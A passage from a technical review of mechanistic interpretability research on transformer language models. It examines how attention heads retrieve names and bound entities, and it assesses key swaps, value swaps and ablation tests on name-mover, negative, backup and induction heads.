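Makelov and colleagues edited name movers' keys, but they changed the queries to match. They expected the model to keep its answer when they changed the repeated name or the order of the names, because the new query would still steer attention away from the new key. The edit is therefore a useful check on their vectors, but it doesn't test what the original query matches.

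### Replacing only the value

*Interpretability in the Wild* left the values largely untested while the model was running on prompts. Dahiya and Blondin (2026) tested them directly in *Copying Before Suppression*, but in other models and early in training. They used the official Pythia models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters, and a separately trained model with 160 million parameters.

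At this stage, all four models favoured the repeated name, and the official ones chose correctly between the two names on only 29% to 36% of prompts. In the official 160M model, the most probable next token was neither name on 98.67% of prompts, so the experiments concern a preference between two names that the model would rarely produce.

To choose the heads, Dahiya and Blondin replaced each head's output in turn on a selection set of prompts. They kept a head if replacing it raised both the probability of the correct name and the three-name margin:

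$$\text{margin} = \ell(\text{IO}) - \max\{\ell(\text{S}),\ \ell(\text{ALT})\}.$$

Here $\ell$ is a logit, S is the repeated name and ALT is a name that does not appear in the prompt. The margin guards against edits that only lower the repeated name's logit without raising the correct name's logit relative to those of other names. They ranked the remaining heads on a separate validation set and fixed the lists of 12 to 22 heads per model before measuring any reported effect.

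They first checked whether the chosen heads pushed the model towards the repeated name. They replaced each head's output at END with its average over prompts in which neither name was repeated. They used an average because an output copied from another prompt could have carried a different name and changed the answer by introducing it. The prompts in the average covered many names in both orders and shared no names or sentence templates with the test prompts. This control-mean replacement raised the logit difference in every model, by 0.180 to 0.804. The three-name margin also rose, but for the retrained 160M model and the 1B model the 95% interval that allowed for shared templates included zero.

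The experimenters then used a value swap to test whether the heads output the particular name they read. In a prompt with "John" at both S1 and S2, they replaced only the chosen heads' values at S1 with values from a donor prompt that had "Mary" at S1 and "John" still at S2. The table shows the change in each logit and in the margin.

| Model | Heads edited | Repeated name | Substituted name | Three-name margin |
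|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160M, retrained | 12 | −0.478 | +0.550 | +0.412 |
| 160M, official | 21 | −2.025 | +2.257 | +0.972 |
| 410M | 17 | −0.732 | +0.754 | +0.596 |
| 1B | 22 | −0.364 | +0.417 | +0.212 |

In all four models, the output followed the name in the value, and every 95% interval for the margin was above zero. The edit may also have raised names in general. In the official 160M model, the substituted name rose by 2.257, but the margin rose by only 0.972. Since the repeated name fell, this difference suggests that the unrelated name also rose.

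To test whether the choice of heads mattered, Dahiya and Blondin built 200 comparison sets for each of the two 160M models. They matched each chosen head with others in its layer on six measures, including attention to the names, output size and how strongly the output favoured the repeated name. In the official model, control-mean replacement of the chosen heads raised the logit difference by 1.092 on these test prompts, while no comparison set exceeded 0.056. In the retrained model, the chosen heads raised it by 0.319 and the best comparison set by 0.316. On the three-name margin, at least one comparison set did better than the chosen heads. The evidence that these heads matter is strong in the official model and fairly weak in the retrained one. These comparisons used control-mean replacement, not the value swap.

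The value swap supports the delivery and effect premises of the lookup claim, but it doesn't test matching. A head that read S1 because of its position, or that spread its attention over every name, would also deliver the new name. The effects in the table come from a set of heads in several layers, not from any single head.

Another of their experiments divided each head's attention equally between the two mentions of the repeated name. In seven combinations of model and training stage, this changed the margin by less than 0.02 on average. But both mentions supply the same name, so the result is little evidence of how a head would choose between "Mary" and "John".

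These heads also may not be the trained models' name movers. Later in training, replacing the same heads had a much smaller effect, and its direction was no longer consistent.

### When both names are repeated

Wang and colleagues summarise the circuit in GPT-2 small as an algorithm that finds the names, removes any that are repeated, and outputs the one that remains. If both names are repeated, the algorithm has no name left to output.

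Wang and colleagues added a sentence like "Mary had a good day" to the prompt, before John gives the drink. The average logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and the model ranked "John" above "Mary" 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence was about John instead, the model ranked "John" higher in only 0.4% of cases, so the extra text alone did not cause the errors. The model still ranked "Mary" higher on most of the altered prompts, which the algorithm does not explain.

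Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, asked whether different heads take over on these prompts. They repeated the path patching on one set of prompts that mentioned "Mary" twice and another that mentioned her three times. In both sets, the same name movers had the largest direct effects on the answer, and the same inhibition heads had the largest effects on the name movers' queries. All 26 of the circuit's original heads remained, and 10 connections were added for each extra mention of "Mary".

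Those connections tend to make the model's answer worse, because they cause the inhibition heads to suppress "Mary" as well as "John". Head 8.6 divides its attention about equally between the second "Mary" and the second "John". Heads 7.3 and 7.9 still attend mainly to the second "John", which helps explain why the model usually answers "Mary". The heads therefore keep their roles, but they suppress repeated names by different amounts rather than removing them all.

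The model also does better when "Mary" comes first. Nainani and colleagues trace this partly to head 2.2, an early head that attends more to whichever name appears first. This fits the large position signal in the original prompts.

Running only the original circuit on these prompts gives a misleadingly good result.

| Mentions of "Mary" | Full model | Original circuit alone | Circuit with added connections |
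|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.484 | 3.119 | 3.119 |
| Two | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.621 |
| Three | 1.227 | 3.174 | 0.974 |

The figures are logit differences. The original circuit scores higher than the full model because the test replaces everything outside the circuit with averages, including the paths that would detect the extra mentions of "Mary". The inhibition heads then receive information about only one repeated name, "John", and suppress it. Without a comparison against the full model, a reader could easily mistake the circuit's score for proof that the original account generalises.

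### The same movers with a different kind of query

Some mover heads can also work with a query that picks out the answer. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) reproduced the name circuit in the larger GPT-2 Medium and compared it with the circuit for a task about coloured objects. A typical prompt lists a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, then asks for the colour of the pencil. Of the 32 most important heads across the two tasks, 25 were shared, including most of the main movers.

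In the colour task, "content gatherer" heads bring information about the question to the final token, where the mover heads use it to determine which object to look for. When Merullo and colleagues stopped the content gatherer heads from attending to the relevant words in the question, accuracy fell from 49.6% to 35%, close to chance for three colours. With the same edit to randomly chosen heads, accuracy was 49.9%.

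The inhibition heads were active in this task too, but they spread their signal over all the colours and so didn't help. Merullo and colleagues adjusted four heads to make the circuit behave more like the one for names, and accuracy rose to 93.7%. The mover heads can therefore respond to either kind of signal, and a key swap might give different results on sentences about names and questions about colours.

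Name-mover heads may also do more than copy names. Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, split the weight matrices of GPT-2 small's heads into separate directions and learned which ones the name task needs. They found several overlapping functions within the name movers. Kissane and colleagues inspected all 144 heads in the model and estimated that about 90% perform at least two tasks. Head 10.2, which can copy names when the main name movers are missing, also copies digits and helps complete web addresses. Replacing a head's whole value changes the input to all of these functions, so something besides the copied name may also affect the answer.

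## What serves as the key: a word, an order of mention or a position

Before running a key swap, an experimenter has to know what the head matches on. In "Ann has a hat", the key at "hat" might contain the name "Ann", a tag the model has given both words, a record that this pair came first, or just the token's position. If the head matches on order of mention and the experimenter swaps only the names in two keys, the head's attention won't change, and the result will look like evidence against lookup. Induction heads take their keys mostly from the preceding token, but in a list of facts the key could be any of these.

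### One set of facts, several answers

Suppose the recipient prompt is "Ann has a hat. Bob has a cup. Eve has a pen. Joe has a map. Sue has a fan. What does Sue have?" The donor prompt is "Here is a list. Bob has a jar. Ann has a box. Joe has a bag. Eve has a pot. What does Ann have?" The experimenter copies the final token's state from the donor into the recipient, at a layer before the model retrieves its answer. The model's answer to the recipient prompt then depends on what the copied state contains.

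| Content of the copied state | Answer in the recipient |
|---|---|
| The name "Ann" | hat |
| "The second pair" | cup |
| The token position of Ann's object | pen |
| The donor's finished answer | box |

The donor opens with a sentence as long as one fact, so Ann's object is at the same position as "pen" in the recipient, even though Ann's pair is only the second.

A shared tag is harder to separate from order of mention. If the model assigns tags in order, the donor's tag for Ann's pair also leads to "cup", so rearranging the sentences cannot distinguish the two accounts. The experimenter has to swap the tags themselves, for example between "cup" and "map". A model that matches on the tag should then answer "map", while one that uses the pair's actual place in the list should still answer "cup".

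Swapping two complete keys before rotation moves the name, the tag and any stored information about order together. If attention follows the swapped keys, the head matches on something in the key, but the experiment doesn't show which of these it is.

### Tags that a pair shares

In *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) found tags of this kind, which they call binding IDs. In their prompts, Alice lives in the capital city of France and Bob in the capital city of Thailand, and the model has to name the city where one of them lives. They proposed that the model adds one tag to "Alice" and "France" and another to "Bob" and "Thailand", then answers by finding the country whose tag matches the person's.

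They first replaced the states at one word, in every layer, with states from the same position in a prompt about other people and countries, keeping the states at the other context words fixed. When they replaced the states at "France" in LLaMA-30b, the model answered questions about Alice with the new country's capital and still answered correctly about Bob. When they replaced the states at both "Alice" and "France", the model linked the new person to the new country and showed no clear preference among answers when asked about Alice.

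Moving the states had much less effect. LLaMA models encode position by rotation, so Feng and Steinhardt could change where a state appeared to be without changing its content. Swapping the apparent positions of the two people barely changed the answers. Swapping the apparent positions of the two countries made the later one somewhat more probable, regardless of whose country it was, which they treat as a general bias towards later tokens. If the model had paired people with countries by token position, its answers would have switched.

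To exchange only the tags, they assumed that each state is the sum of a vector for the word and a vector for the tag. Let $z_1$ and $z_2$ be the states at the first and second country. The difference between their tags is then

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[z_2] - \mathbb{E}[z_1],$$

with the averages taken over 500 prompts so that the particular countries cancel out. Adding $\Delta$ to the first country's state and subtracting it from the second exchanges the tags and leaves the words alone. The table shows how often the model still answered according to the original pairs.

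| Tags exchanged | Question about first person | Question about second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Countries' tags | 0% | 3% |
| People's tags | 0% | 1% |
| Both | 97% | 99% |
| Random vectors of the same length added to both | 97% | 100% |

Accuracy near zero means the model consistently gave each person the other's city. If the edit had only made the model choose between the two cities at random, accuracy would have been near 50%. Exchanging both sets of tags made them match again.

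Since $\Delta$ comes from an average over many prompts, the first pair's tag must be similar whatever words the pair contains. The tag therefore records order. This doesn't conflict with the result of moving the states, because each state already contained its tag when the experimenters moved it.

The tags also carry over between tasks. In prompts with three pairs, erasing the tags reduced accuracy to about chance (33%). Restoring them with vectors from the same task raised accuracy to 88%, compared with 71% for vectors from a task about coloured shapes and 87% for vectors from prompts that list all the people before any of the countries. Random vectors left it at 31%. When Feng and Steinhardt tried intermediate vectors in LLaMA-13b, the model confused pairs whose tags were close together but not pairs whose tags were far apart.

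Not every task uses these tags. In a multiple-choice task, the instruction-tuned model Tulu-13b read a list that assigned the letters C and A to "Negative" and "Positive". The donor prompt swapped the letters. Copying only the states at the last token of an option's word and the space after it almost completely reversed the model's choice of letter. Those tokens were identical in both prompts, so their states must have recorded the letter itself. If they had recorded an order tag instead, copying them would have changed nothing, because the options came in the same order in both prompts.

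### A pointer, an address and a payload

Prakash and colleagues traced tags that mark order of mention through two successive lookups in Llama-3-70B-Instruct. In one story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the question is what Carla believes the cup contains.

| | Pointer at the final token | Address at the drink | Payload at the drink |
|---|---|---|---|
| First lookup | "Second character, second object" | "Second character, second object" | "Second drink" |
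| Second lookup | "Second drink" | "Second drink" | "coffee" |

The payload of the first lookup is an order tag, which becomes the pointer for the second lookup, so a value doesn't have to contain a word. Swapping values in the first lookup would deliver a different order tag, and the word would change only after the second lookup.

The experimenters changed the addresses, but not the words or the question, by using a donor with the same two events in reverse order. They copied the state at each drink to the same drink in the recipient, so the word "beer" stayed in place but had the tags of the second event. When asked about Carla's cup, the model answered "beer". The edit worked best between layers 33 and 38. The edit also moved the first lookup's address and payload together, so it can't separate their effects.

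Together with the edits described earlier, this gives one intervention for each stage:

| What the edit changes | Where | Layers | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tags at their source | Characters and objects, with the drinks' states fixed | 20–34 | The other drink |
| The address and first payload | Drinks | 33–38 | The other drink |
| The pointer to the drink | Final token | 34–52 | The other drink |
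| The retrieved word | Final token | After 56 | The donor's drink |

In another experiment, Prakash and colleagues changed a pointer and an address separately. They added a sentence about whether one character could observe the other. The donor prompt had "can" in place of "cannot", which should change the answer from "unknown" to a drink. Copying the states of that sentence between layers 10 and 23 produced this change, as did copying those of the question and answer tokens after layer 31. Between layers 24 and 31, the answer changed only when both edits were made together. They conclude that the sentence held an address and the later tokens held a pointer, so changing only one left the two mismatched. The result fits that account well, but it could also arise if the model had divided the information between the two places.

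### How the mix changes along a list

The main experiments behind these accounts used two or three facts. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used lists of up to 20 facts and found that models combine three ways of retrieving a linked word. Positional retrieval uses the pair's place in the list, meaning its order of mention rather than its token position. Lexical retrieval uses the word in the question. Reflexive retrieval uses a pointer to the answer token itself.

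The table gives the prompts for the earlier example. The original question is about Tim and the donor's question is about Ann. Copying the donor's final-token state leads to "jam" if the lookup uses place in the list, "ale" if it uses the name "Ann" and "pie" if it uses a pointer.

| Place in list | Original | Donor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann, ale | Joe, ale |
| 2 | Joe, jam | Ann, pie |
| 3 | Pete, pie | Pete, jam |
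| 4 | Tim, tea | Tim, tea |

Some questions require reflexive retrieval, even though it may seem redundant. For "Who loves tea?", the answer "Tim" comes before "tea" in the text. The model computes the key at "Tim" before it reaches "tea", so that key can't contain "tea". Instead, the model has to use "tea" to find a pointer to "Tim", then follow that pointer back.

To check that "pie" came from a pointer rather than a finished answer, the experimenters replaced it in the donor with "cod", which the original prompt didn't contain. Copying the state at the last layer before retrieval did not make the model answer "cod", but copying it one layer later did. The earlier state therefore held a pointer that had nothing to match in the original prompt.

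In lists of 20, the donor's place in the list almost entirely determined the answer when it was the first or last place. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of answers, and the lexical mechanism mattered most when the answer was the last word of its group, the reflexive mechanism when it was the first. Many of the other answers came from places next to the one the donor pointed to, which would make sense if neighbouring places in the middle have similar tags, like the close tags that confused LLaMA-13b. The pattern held in nine models from three families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

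Gur-Arieh and colleagues fitted a simple formula to the model's scores. If the three mechanisms point to places $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$, the score of the answer at place $i$ is

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}(i;\, i_P, \sigma^2) + w_{\text{lex}}\,[i = i_L] + w_{\text{ref}}\,[i = i_R].$$

The first term is a bell curve around the indicated place, and its width $\sigma$ depends on that place. Each bracket is 1 when the places match and 0 otherwise, and the lexical and reflexive weights vary along the list. In Gemma-2-2b, the formula's predictions had an average similarity of 0.95 to the model's answer probabilities, on a scale from 0 to 1. A prediction that put all the probability on $i_P$ scored 0.44, below the 0.50 for giving every place the same probability. The bell curve alone scored between 0.69 and 0.84, so place in the list still explains much of the behaviour when the formula treats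 it as imprecise.

They also edited the states in the list itself. If the pen is in box A and the ball is in box Q, a donor with the objects swapped has a state at "A" that records "ball" instead of "pen". Copying the donor's states to the same letters changes the object recorded at each letter, but not the letter or its place in the list. These edits redirected the model about as often as the matching edits at the final token. They worked in layers 12 to 19 for place and words, but in layers 6 to 12 for reflexive pointers, probably because following a pointer takes an extra retrieval.

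A key swap may therefore fail at one position in a list and succeed at another. If the list has only two facts, exchanging just the names in the keys might do little, because position is enough to choose between them. The same exchange might redirect the answer for items in the middle of a list of 20. When the researchers added thousands of tokens of filler, the lexical mechanism weakened and the positional mechanism became less precise, except at the first group.

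The same architecture can also learn to rely on different keys for the same task, depending on its training. In *Seeing to Generalize*, Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer to find the item linked to a coloured shape, with at most eight shapes in each prompt. After training on text alone, the model scored 37.2% on longer lists, and the same kind of patching test found that its final layer relied almost entirely on position. They then continued training with pictures of the shapes, whose layout gave no reliable order, before bringing text back. Accuracy on longer lists of text rose to 69.5%, and the model now matched mainly on content. Spacing out the text with filler tokens during training raised accuracy only to 57.5%.

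### When the model has to work out the key

In most of these experiments, the question contains the word that identifies the right fact, but Kale, Baser and Vishwanath (2026), in *The Key Handoff*, used questions that don't. For example, if the ball belongs to Alice and Alice is in the garden, a model asked where the ball is must work out "Alice" before it can look up "garden". They tested five ordinary transformers and seven hybrids on lists of 17 facts, which in the main version used arbitrary letter strings and numbers rather than names and places.

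In the donor prompt, the ball belongs to Alice, and row 14 of the list puts her in the office. In the recipient prompt, Alice is in the garden, Carol is in the hall, and row 14 puts Bob in the kitchen. The recipient's question is about another object, and the answer to it is "bedroom". The experimenters copied the final token's state from the donor into the recipient.

| Content of the copied state | Place that gains |
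|---|---|
| The finished answer | office |
| "Alice" | garden |
| "Row 14" | kitchen |
| None of these | No prediction for hall |

They measured the key's effect as the rise in the logit for "garden" minus the rise in the logit for "hall", and the row's effect as the rise for "kitchen" minus the rise for "hall". The places swapped roles across prompts, so a general preference for "garden" could not be mistaken for retrieval by name.

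At the layer where the key had its largest effect, the key and row effects were 1.13 and 0.36 in Nvidia's hybrid Nemotron-H, and 1.07 and 0.25 in IBM's hybrid Granite-H. The key had the larger effect in most of the twelve models, but the two effects were similar in Qwen2.5-7B and Falcon-H1-7B, and the row had the larger effect in Qwen2.5-14B.

Kale and colleagues ran two further tests on three hybrids. In the rebinding test, they kept the donor's state fixed and moved Alice to different places in the recipient. In the row-mismatch test, they made the donor's row and the key lead to different places. The table shows how often the key's place ranked first among seven candidates (chance is 14%).

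| Test | Nemotron-H | Granite-H | Nemotron-3 Nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebinding | 86% | 71% | 67% |
| Row mismatch | 39% | 35% | 28% |

The rebinding results show that the copied state makes the model answer with whatever the recipient pairs with Alice. The row-mismatch results are much weaker, and the key's place was usually not the model's top answer. Nemotron-H and Granite-H answered about 99% of questions correctly when asked about the key directly, so difficulty with the recipient's facts doesn't explain the weaker results. The key's place still gained 0.86 logits more than the row's in Nemotron-H and 0.89 more in Granite-H. The state seems to contain both a key and a weaker pointer to the row.

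Replacing the donor's state with one from a related prompt supports this reading. When the replacement shared only the key, the odds of the key's place against the recipient's other candidates rose by a factor of 3.2 to 3.4 in the three models. When it shared only the answer or only the row, those odds fell by about 40% to 50%.

The effect of editing the key also depends on the layer. In every model, it was largest just before the layer that did most to turn the key into an answer. After that layer, the effect shrank or disappeared, but a simple classifier could still identify the key from the state in 62% to 86% of cases, against 33% by chance. So finding a name in a state doesn't show that the model still uses it as a key.

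### From token states to heads

Most of these experiments copy or edit whole token states, so they show what the key contains more clearly than what a single head does. As with other such interventions, the edits may also create states that the model would not normally produce. Far fewer experiments edit the keys that chosen heads read, as Gandikota and colleagues do in their image task.

A network can use shared tags without attention. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks from scratch on sequences such as "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the right answer is "tall". Exchanging the tags switched the answer in 100% of cases, both in a transformer and in a plain network with no attention heads. The variety of the training data mattered more than attention did. In the transformer, the rate fell to 23% with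 a vocabulary of five words, and to 44% when each word in training was always a name or always an attribute. A successful tag exchange is therefore good evidence of how a network represents pairs, but not good evidence that an attention head retrieves them.

Kale and colleagues tested the heads more directly. At the layer that contributed most to the answer, they copied in the donor's state and recorded how each head's output changed. They then added the changes from eight selected heads to an otherwise unedited run. In the reverse test, they copied in the donor's state but held some or all of the layer's 32 heads at their original outputs. The experiments covered both the rebinding and row-mismatch tests.

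| Model | Effect reproduced by eight heads | Effect left with those eight held fixed | Effect left with all heads held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-H | About 100% | 8–16% | About 0% |
| Granite-H | 69–75% | 32–40% | About 0% |
| Nemotron-3 Nano | 93–96% | 22–23% | 36–39% |

The eight heads did better than every random set of eight that the researchers tried. In Nano, some of the effect remains because there is another attention layer later. More of the effect remains when all the heads are held fixed than when only the eight are, because the other 24 heads slightly counteract it.

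To test whether these heads were passing on an answer they had already found in the donor prompt, the experimenters gave all the layer's heads the outputs they had produced in that prompt. This removed most of the effect, so the heads must use the recipient's own facts. The evidence that these groups of heads retrieve information is strong, but edits to head outputs don't separate the keys from the values or show what any one of the eight does.

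Hybrids also allow a test of retrieval after the last attention layer. Many of their recurrent layers keep a memory in which each earlier token stores a value under a key. Leaving out the factor by which older entries fade, the final token reads

$$y = \sum_s (c \cdot b_s)\,x_s,$$

where $c$ is its query, $b_s$ is the key from token $s$, and $x_s$ is the value. This resembles attention without the softmax. Kale and colleagues replaced the memory with one from a prompt in which Alice and Bob had exchanged places, leaving the query as it was. In four of seven hybrids, this raised the odds of Alice's new place against her old one by a factor of 1.3 to 2.7, although it rarely changed the model's first choice.

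They then rearranged the rows so that Alice's new place was no longer in her original row. In the two models they tested, the place stored with Alice gained more than the place now in her original row, 1.9 times as much in Nemotron-H and 1.4 times as much in Granite-4.0-H-Small. This retrieval depends on the key rather than the row, and no attention head performs it.

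## Heads whose attention looks right but which fail causal tests

Some heads show the attention pattern expected of retrieval without retrieving anything the model uses. A head can attend to exactly the word that the lookup claim predicts and then lower that word's score, add almost nothing, or write something the answer doesn't depend on. Checking the attention pattern can't detect any of this because the pattern doesn't show what the head writes.

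It also matters which causal test a head fails, since each test bears on a different premise.

| Test | What a failure suggests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation doesn't change the answer | The model can answer without this head while the others are working | Whether the head performs lookup |
| Value swap doesn't change the answer | The answer doesn't depend on what the head reads at that position | How the head chose the position |
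| Key swap doesn't move the attention | The head doesn't match on the content that was exchanged | Whether it matches on something else, such as order of mention |

Most of the evidence on such heads comes from ablations and from calculations on their weights. None of the studies discussed here swapped keys or values in its main experiments. The heads that fail have usually failed an ablation, and nobody knows how they would do on key swaps or value swaps.

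### Heads that write against the word they attend to

Wang and colleagues searched GPT-2 small for heads that directly affect the choice between "Mary" and "John", and found two, 10.7 and 11.10, that push the model towards the wrong name. They called these heads negative name movers. Replacing either head's output with its output from a prompt about unrelated names raised the logit difference. Yet both heads attend to names much as the name movers do. To find out what they write, the team repeated the copying-score calculation with the sign of the output-value circuit reversed. The name a head attended to was then among the five highest-scoring tokens in 98% of cases, compared with 12% for an average head.

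McDougall and colleagues later showed that, in ordinary text, head 10.7 similarly suppresses words that the model is about to repeat. They call this copy suppression.

To test what the head matches on, McDougall and colleagues gave it a query made only of the direction that represents a prediction of one token, and compared it with keys made from every token in the vocabulary. As reported earlier, the best match was nearly always the token's own key. But GPT-2 uses the same matrix to read tokens in and to predict them, so the head might match any two similar vectors. To check this, they replaced the prediction in the query with the token's ordinary representation early in the model. The tokens matched their own keys much less well, so the head does seem to respond to predictions in particular.

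The output-side test used a similarly artificial setting, in which the head attends to one position that holds information about one token. For 98.86% of the vocabulary, the attended token was among the 5% whose scores fell most. The result carries over reasonably well to real text. In 78.24% of cases where head 10.7 attended strongly to a word in a large sample of web pages, that word was among the ten it suppressed most.

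These calculations don't show how much of the head's work is copy suppression. To measure that, McDougall and colleagues deleted everything else the head does. They kept its reading of a context token only if that token was among the 5% that the model was predicting most strongly at that point, and they kept only the part of the output that lowered the same token's score. They then measured how far this edit moved the model's predictions from their original values, using KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. If $D_{\text{kept}}$ is the average divergence after this edit and $D_{\text{ablated}}$ is the average after mean ablation of the head's direct effect, the share explained is

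$$1 - \frac{D_{\text{kept}}}{D_{\text{ablated}}}.$$

The result was 76.9% with both restrictions, 81.1% with only the output restricted, and 95.2% with only the source tokens restricted. The separate losses of 18.9 and 4.8 points add up to about the 23.1 points lost with both, so the two restrictions seem to discard mostly different behaviour. In the one percent of cases where ablating the head did the most damage, the account explained 88.1% of the head's effect.

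Removing head 10.7 changes the model's predictions, so it passes its ablation test. The only failed prediction is that it would raise the score of the word it attends to. It lowers that score instead, so a value swap should still work on it, with the sign reversed.

The same head also had the strongest negative effect in GPT-2 small on repeated random tokens, where it attends to the token that should come next and lowers that token's score. That attention pattern would get a high induction score. Across several GPT-2 and Pythia models, heads that suppress names also tend to suppress repeated random tokens, so the behaviour isn't limited to sentences with names. In GPT-2 Medium, the key-side test identified two of the three heads that most favoured the wrong name.

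It is less clear why models learn such heads. Wang and colleagues suggested that the heads hedge against confident mistakes. In line with this, McDougall and colleagues found that head 10.7 reduces GPT-2 small's overconfidence, while most other heads increase it. They treat hedging as one of several possible explanations. A simpler one is that the heads correct crude copying by earlier layers.

### Heads that do little until others are removed

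Backup name movers contribute little to the answer in a normal run, but copy the correct name once the main name movers are removed. An experimenter who removes one head at a time will underestimate both the main and the backup heads.

Suppose a name mover adds 2.0 to the logit difference, and a backup head adds nothing while the name mover is working but 1.8 when it isn't. Removing the name mover lowers the logit difference by only 0.2, and removing the backup head has no effect. Someone who ran only these two ablations might conclude that neither head matters much, but removing both heads lowers the logit difference by 2.0.

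An ablation that doesn't change the answer is therefore weak evidence against lookup, because other components may compensate for the missing head. To find out whether the head itself retrieves the name, an experimenter has to measure its contribution with later heads held fixed, or remove the likely substitutes at the same time.

McDougall and colleagues measured who does the compensating. They removed the three name movers in GPT-2 small and recorded each later head's contribution to the logit difference before ($x_c$) and after ($y_c$). The share of the compensation that comes from head $c$ is

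$$\frac{y_c - x_c}{\sum_i (y_i - x_i)}.$$

The two negative heads, 10.7 and 11.10, accounted for 39% of the recovery in logit difference after the name movers were removed, without copying anything. While the name movers are active, the negative heads suppress a strong prediction of "Mary". Removing the name movers leaves less to suppress, so the negative heads lower the logit difference by less. If a negative head's contribution goes from −1.5 to −0.5, for example, the logit difference rises by one point.

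The backup heads work differently, as the weights show:

| Head | When name movers predict a name | Effect of attending to the name |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | Attends to it more | Lowers its score |
| Backup | Attends to it less | Raises its score |

The name movers' output thus affects where both kinds of head attend. In an intact run, a backup head may not put much attention on the right name, and a key swap might have no effect. The same swap could work after the name movers have been removed. The lookup claim can therefore hold for a backup head under one condition and not the other, so anyone reporting a failed test should say which heads were active.

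Most backup heads seem to respond to something that nobody has yet identified in the name movers' output, rather than to the prediction of "Mary" itself. McDougall and colleagues removed the direction that represents this prediction from the change that reached later heads' queries, and most backup heads compensated about as much as before. The negative heads, by contrast, do something close to detecting that "Mary" is already the predicted answer.

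Compensation should affect swaps as well as ablations. If a value swap makes a name mover write "John" instead of "Mary", the negative heads should begin to suppress "John" and suppress "Mary" less. The final logit difference would then change less than the name mover's own output did. This is another reason to record what the edited head writes as well as the model's answer.

### Attention patterns that a task doesn't depend on

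The dispute over induction heads has mostly been about few-shot prompts, which contain several worked examples of a task followed by a new case for the model to answer. Olsson and colleagues argued in 2022 that induction heads account for much of a model's ability to learn a task from such examples. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose outputs carry a compact representation of the task, such as "give the antonym".

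They chose the induction heads by attention alone, using an induction score on 50 random tokens repeated once. They chose the function-vector heads by a causal test. For each task, they averaged a head's output over many normal prompts. They then shuffled the answers in the worked examples, so that the prompt no longer showed the task, and replaced the head's output with the average. A head's score is the resulting rise in the probability of the correct answer.

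Across 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, induction heads and function-vector heads were mostly separate. In seven models, the top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score did not overlap, and in the other five the overlap was 5–15%. The two scores were still related, since function-vector heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and induction heads ranked similarly high on the function-vector score.

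Yin and Steinhardt removed between 1% and 20% of heads by replacing their outputs with averages, then tested the models on 19 tasks with ten worked examples each. Removing the top induction heads hurt accuracy more than removing random heads. When they kept any induction head that was also in the top 2% for function vectors, most of the drop in accuracy disappeared, and in models above a billion parameters the remaining drop was comparable to that from removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads still hurt accuracy substantially when they kept the top induction heads.

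The comparison somewhat favors the causally selected heads, which were chosen for their effect on few-shot tasks, while the induction heads were chosen only for attending to the right place on random tokens. Yin and Steinhardt used separate tasks for selection and testing, but the tasks were of the same general kind, so we should expect the causally selected heads to do better. The near-null result for induction heads is therefore more informative than the gap between the groups.

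Even that result is limited to particular tasks, many of which ask for an answer that isn't in the prompt, such as an antonym. A head that copies from the prompt would help little with these however well it worked, so failing an ablation on them doesn't show that a head fails to copy. Removing induction heads did more damage than removing function-vector heads on another measure, how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. This was true in models above 345 million parameters, though the difference shrank with scale. Repetition is common in ordinary text, and copying seems to be useful there.

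A head's function can also change during training. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many of the function-vector heads had high induction scores early on that later declined. Yin and Steinhardt never saw a head change in the opposite direction. An attention score measured early in training may therefore be weak evidence of what the same head does at the end.

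#### Strengthening the pattern in training

Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, asked whether making the pattern stronger makes it more useful. They trained models of 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters on ordinary text, and others on the same text with short copying exercises mixed in. Each exercise was a sequence of 20 random tokens followed by the same sequence, its reverse, or one of the two chosen at random. At the start of training, an exercise came before about half of the natural texts, and this share fell steadily to zero. All models of a given size used the same amount of computation.

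In the two smaller sizes, the exercises made induction heads appear about two or three layers earlier. The exercises didn't improve few-shot performance. At 1 billion parameters, the model trained only on natural text did clearly better on 19 simple tasks such as picking or altering a word. Models trained only on natural text also predicted ordinary text better at every size.

Sabry and Belz then removed the heads with the highest induction scores in each layer, or the same number of random heads. The table shows the percentage change in the average score on the 19 tasks, with the change for random heads in brackets.

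| Training text | 0.13B model | 0.5B model | 1B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural text only | −22.6 (+17.0) | −14.6 (−4.2) | −19.5 (−4.0) |
| With forward copies | −4.9 (+7.3) | −10.3 (+3.8) | −14.5 (−2.6) |
| With reversed copies | −5.3 (+5.3) | −8.3 (−1.2) | −12.9 (+0.7) |
| With both | −19.2 (0.0) | −12.5 (0.0) | −8.7 (−4.0) |

They conclude that natural text produces induction heads the model depends on, while the exercises produce more redundant ones. The drops are largest for natural text at every size. But if you subtract the effect of removing random heads, the drop at 0.5 billion parameters is larger for forward copies (14.1 points) than for natural text (10.4 points). The conclusion still holds at the other two sizes.

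There are other reasons for caution. Removing random heads from the smallest natural-text model improved its score by 17%, which suggests that the measure is noisy. The rule for choosing heads takes at least one from each layer, and only three of the twelve it chose in that model had a positive induction score. If the ablation used the same rule, most of the heads it removed weren't induction heads in any useful sense. At 1 billion parameters, the natural-text model had both the stronger early pattern and the greater reliance on it, so the two go together at that size.

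The study is good evidence that strengthening an attention pattern needn't improve the behaviour people associate with it. It is weaker evidence that the pattern played no role, because removing the selected heads hurt more than removing random ones in all twelve models.

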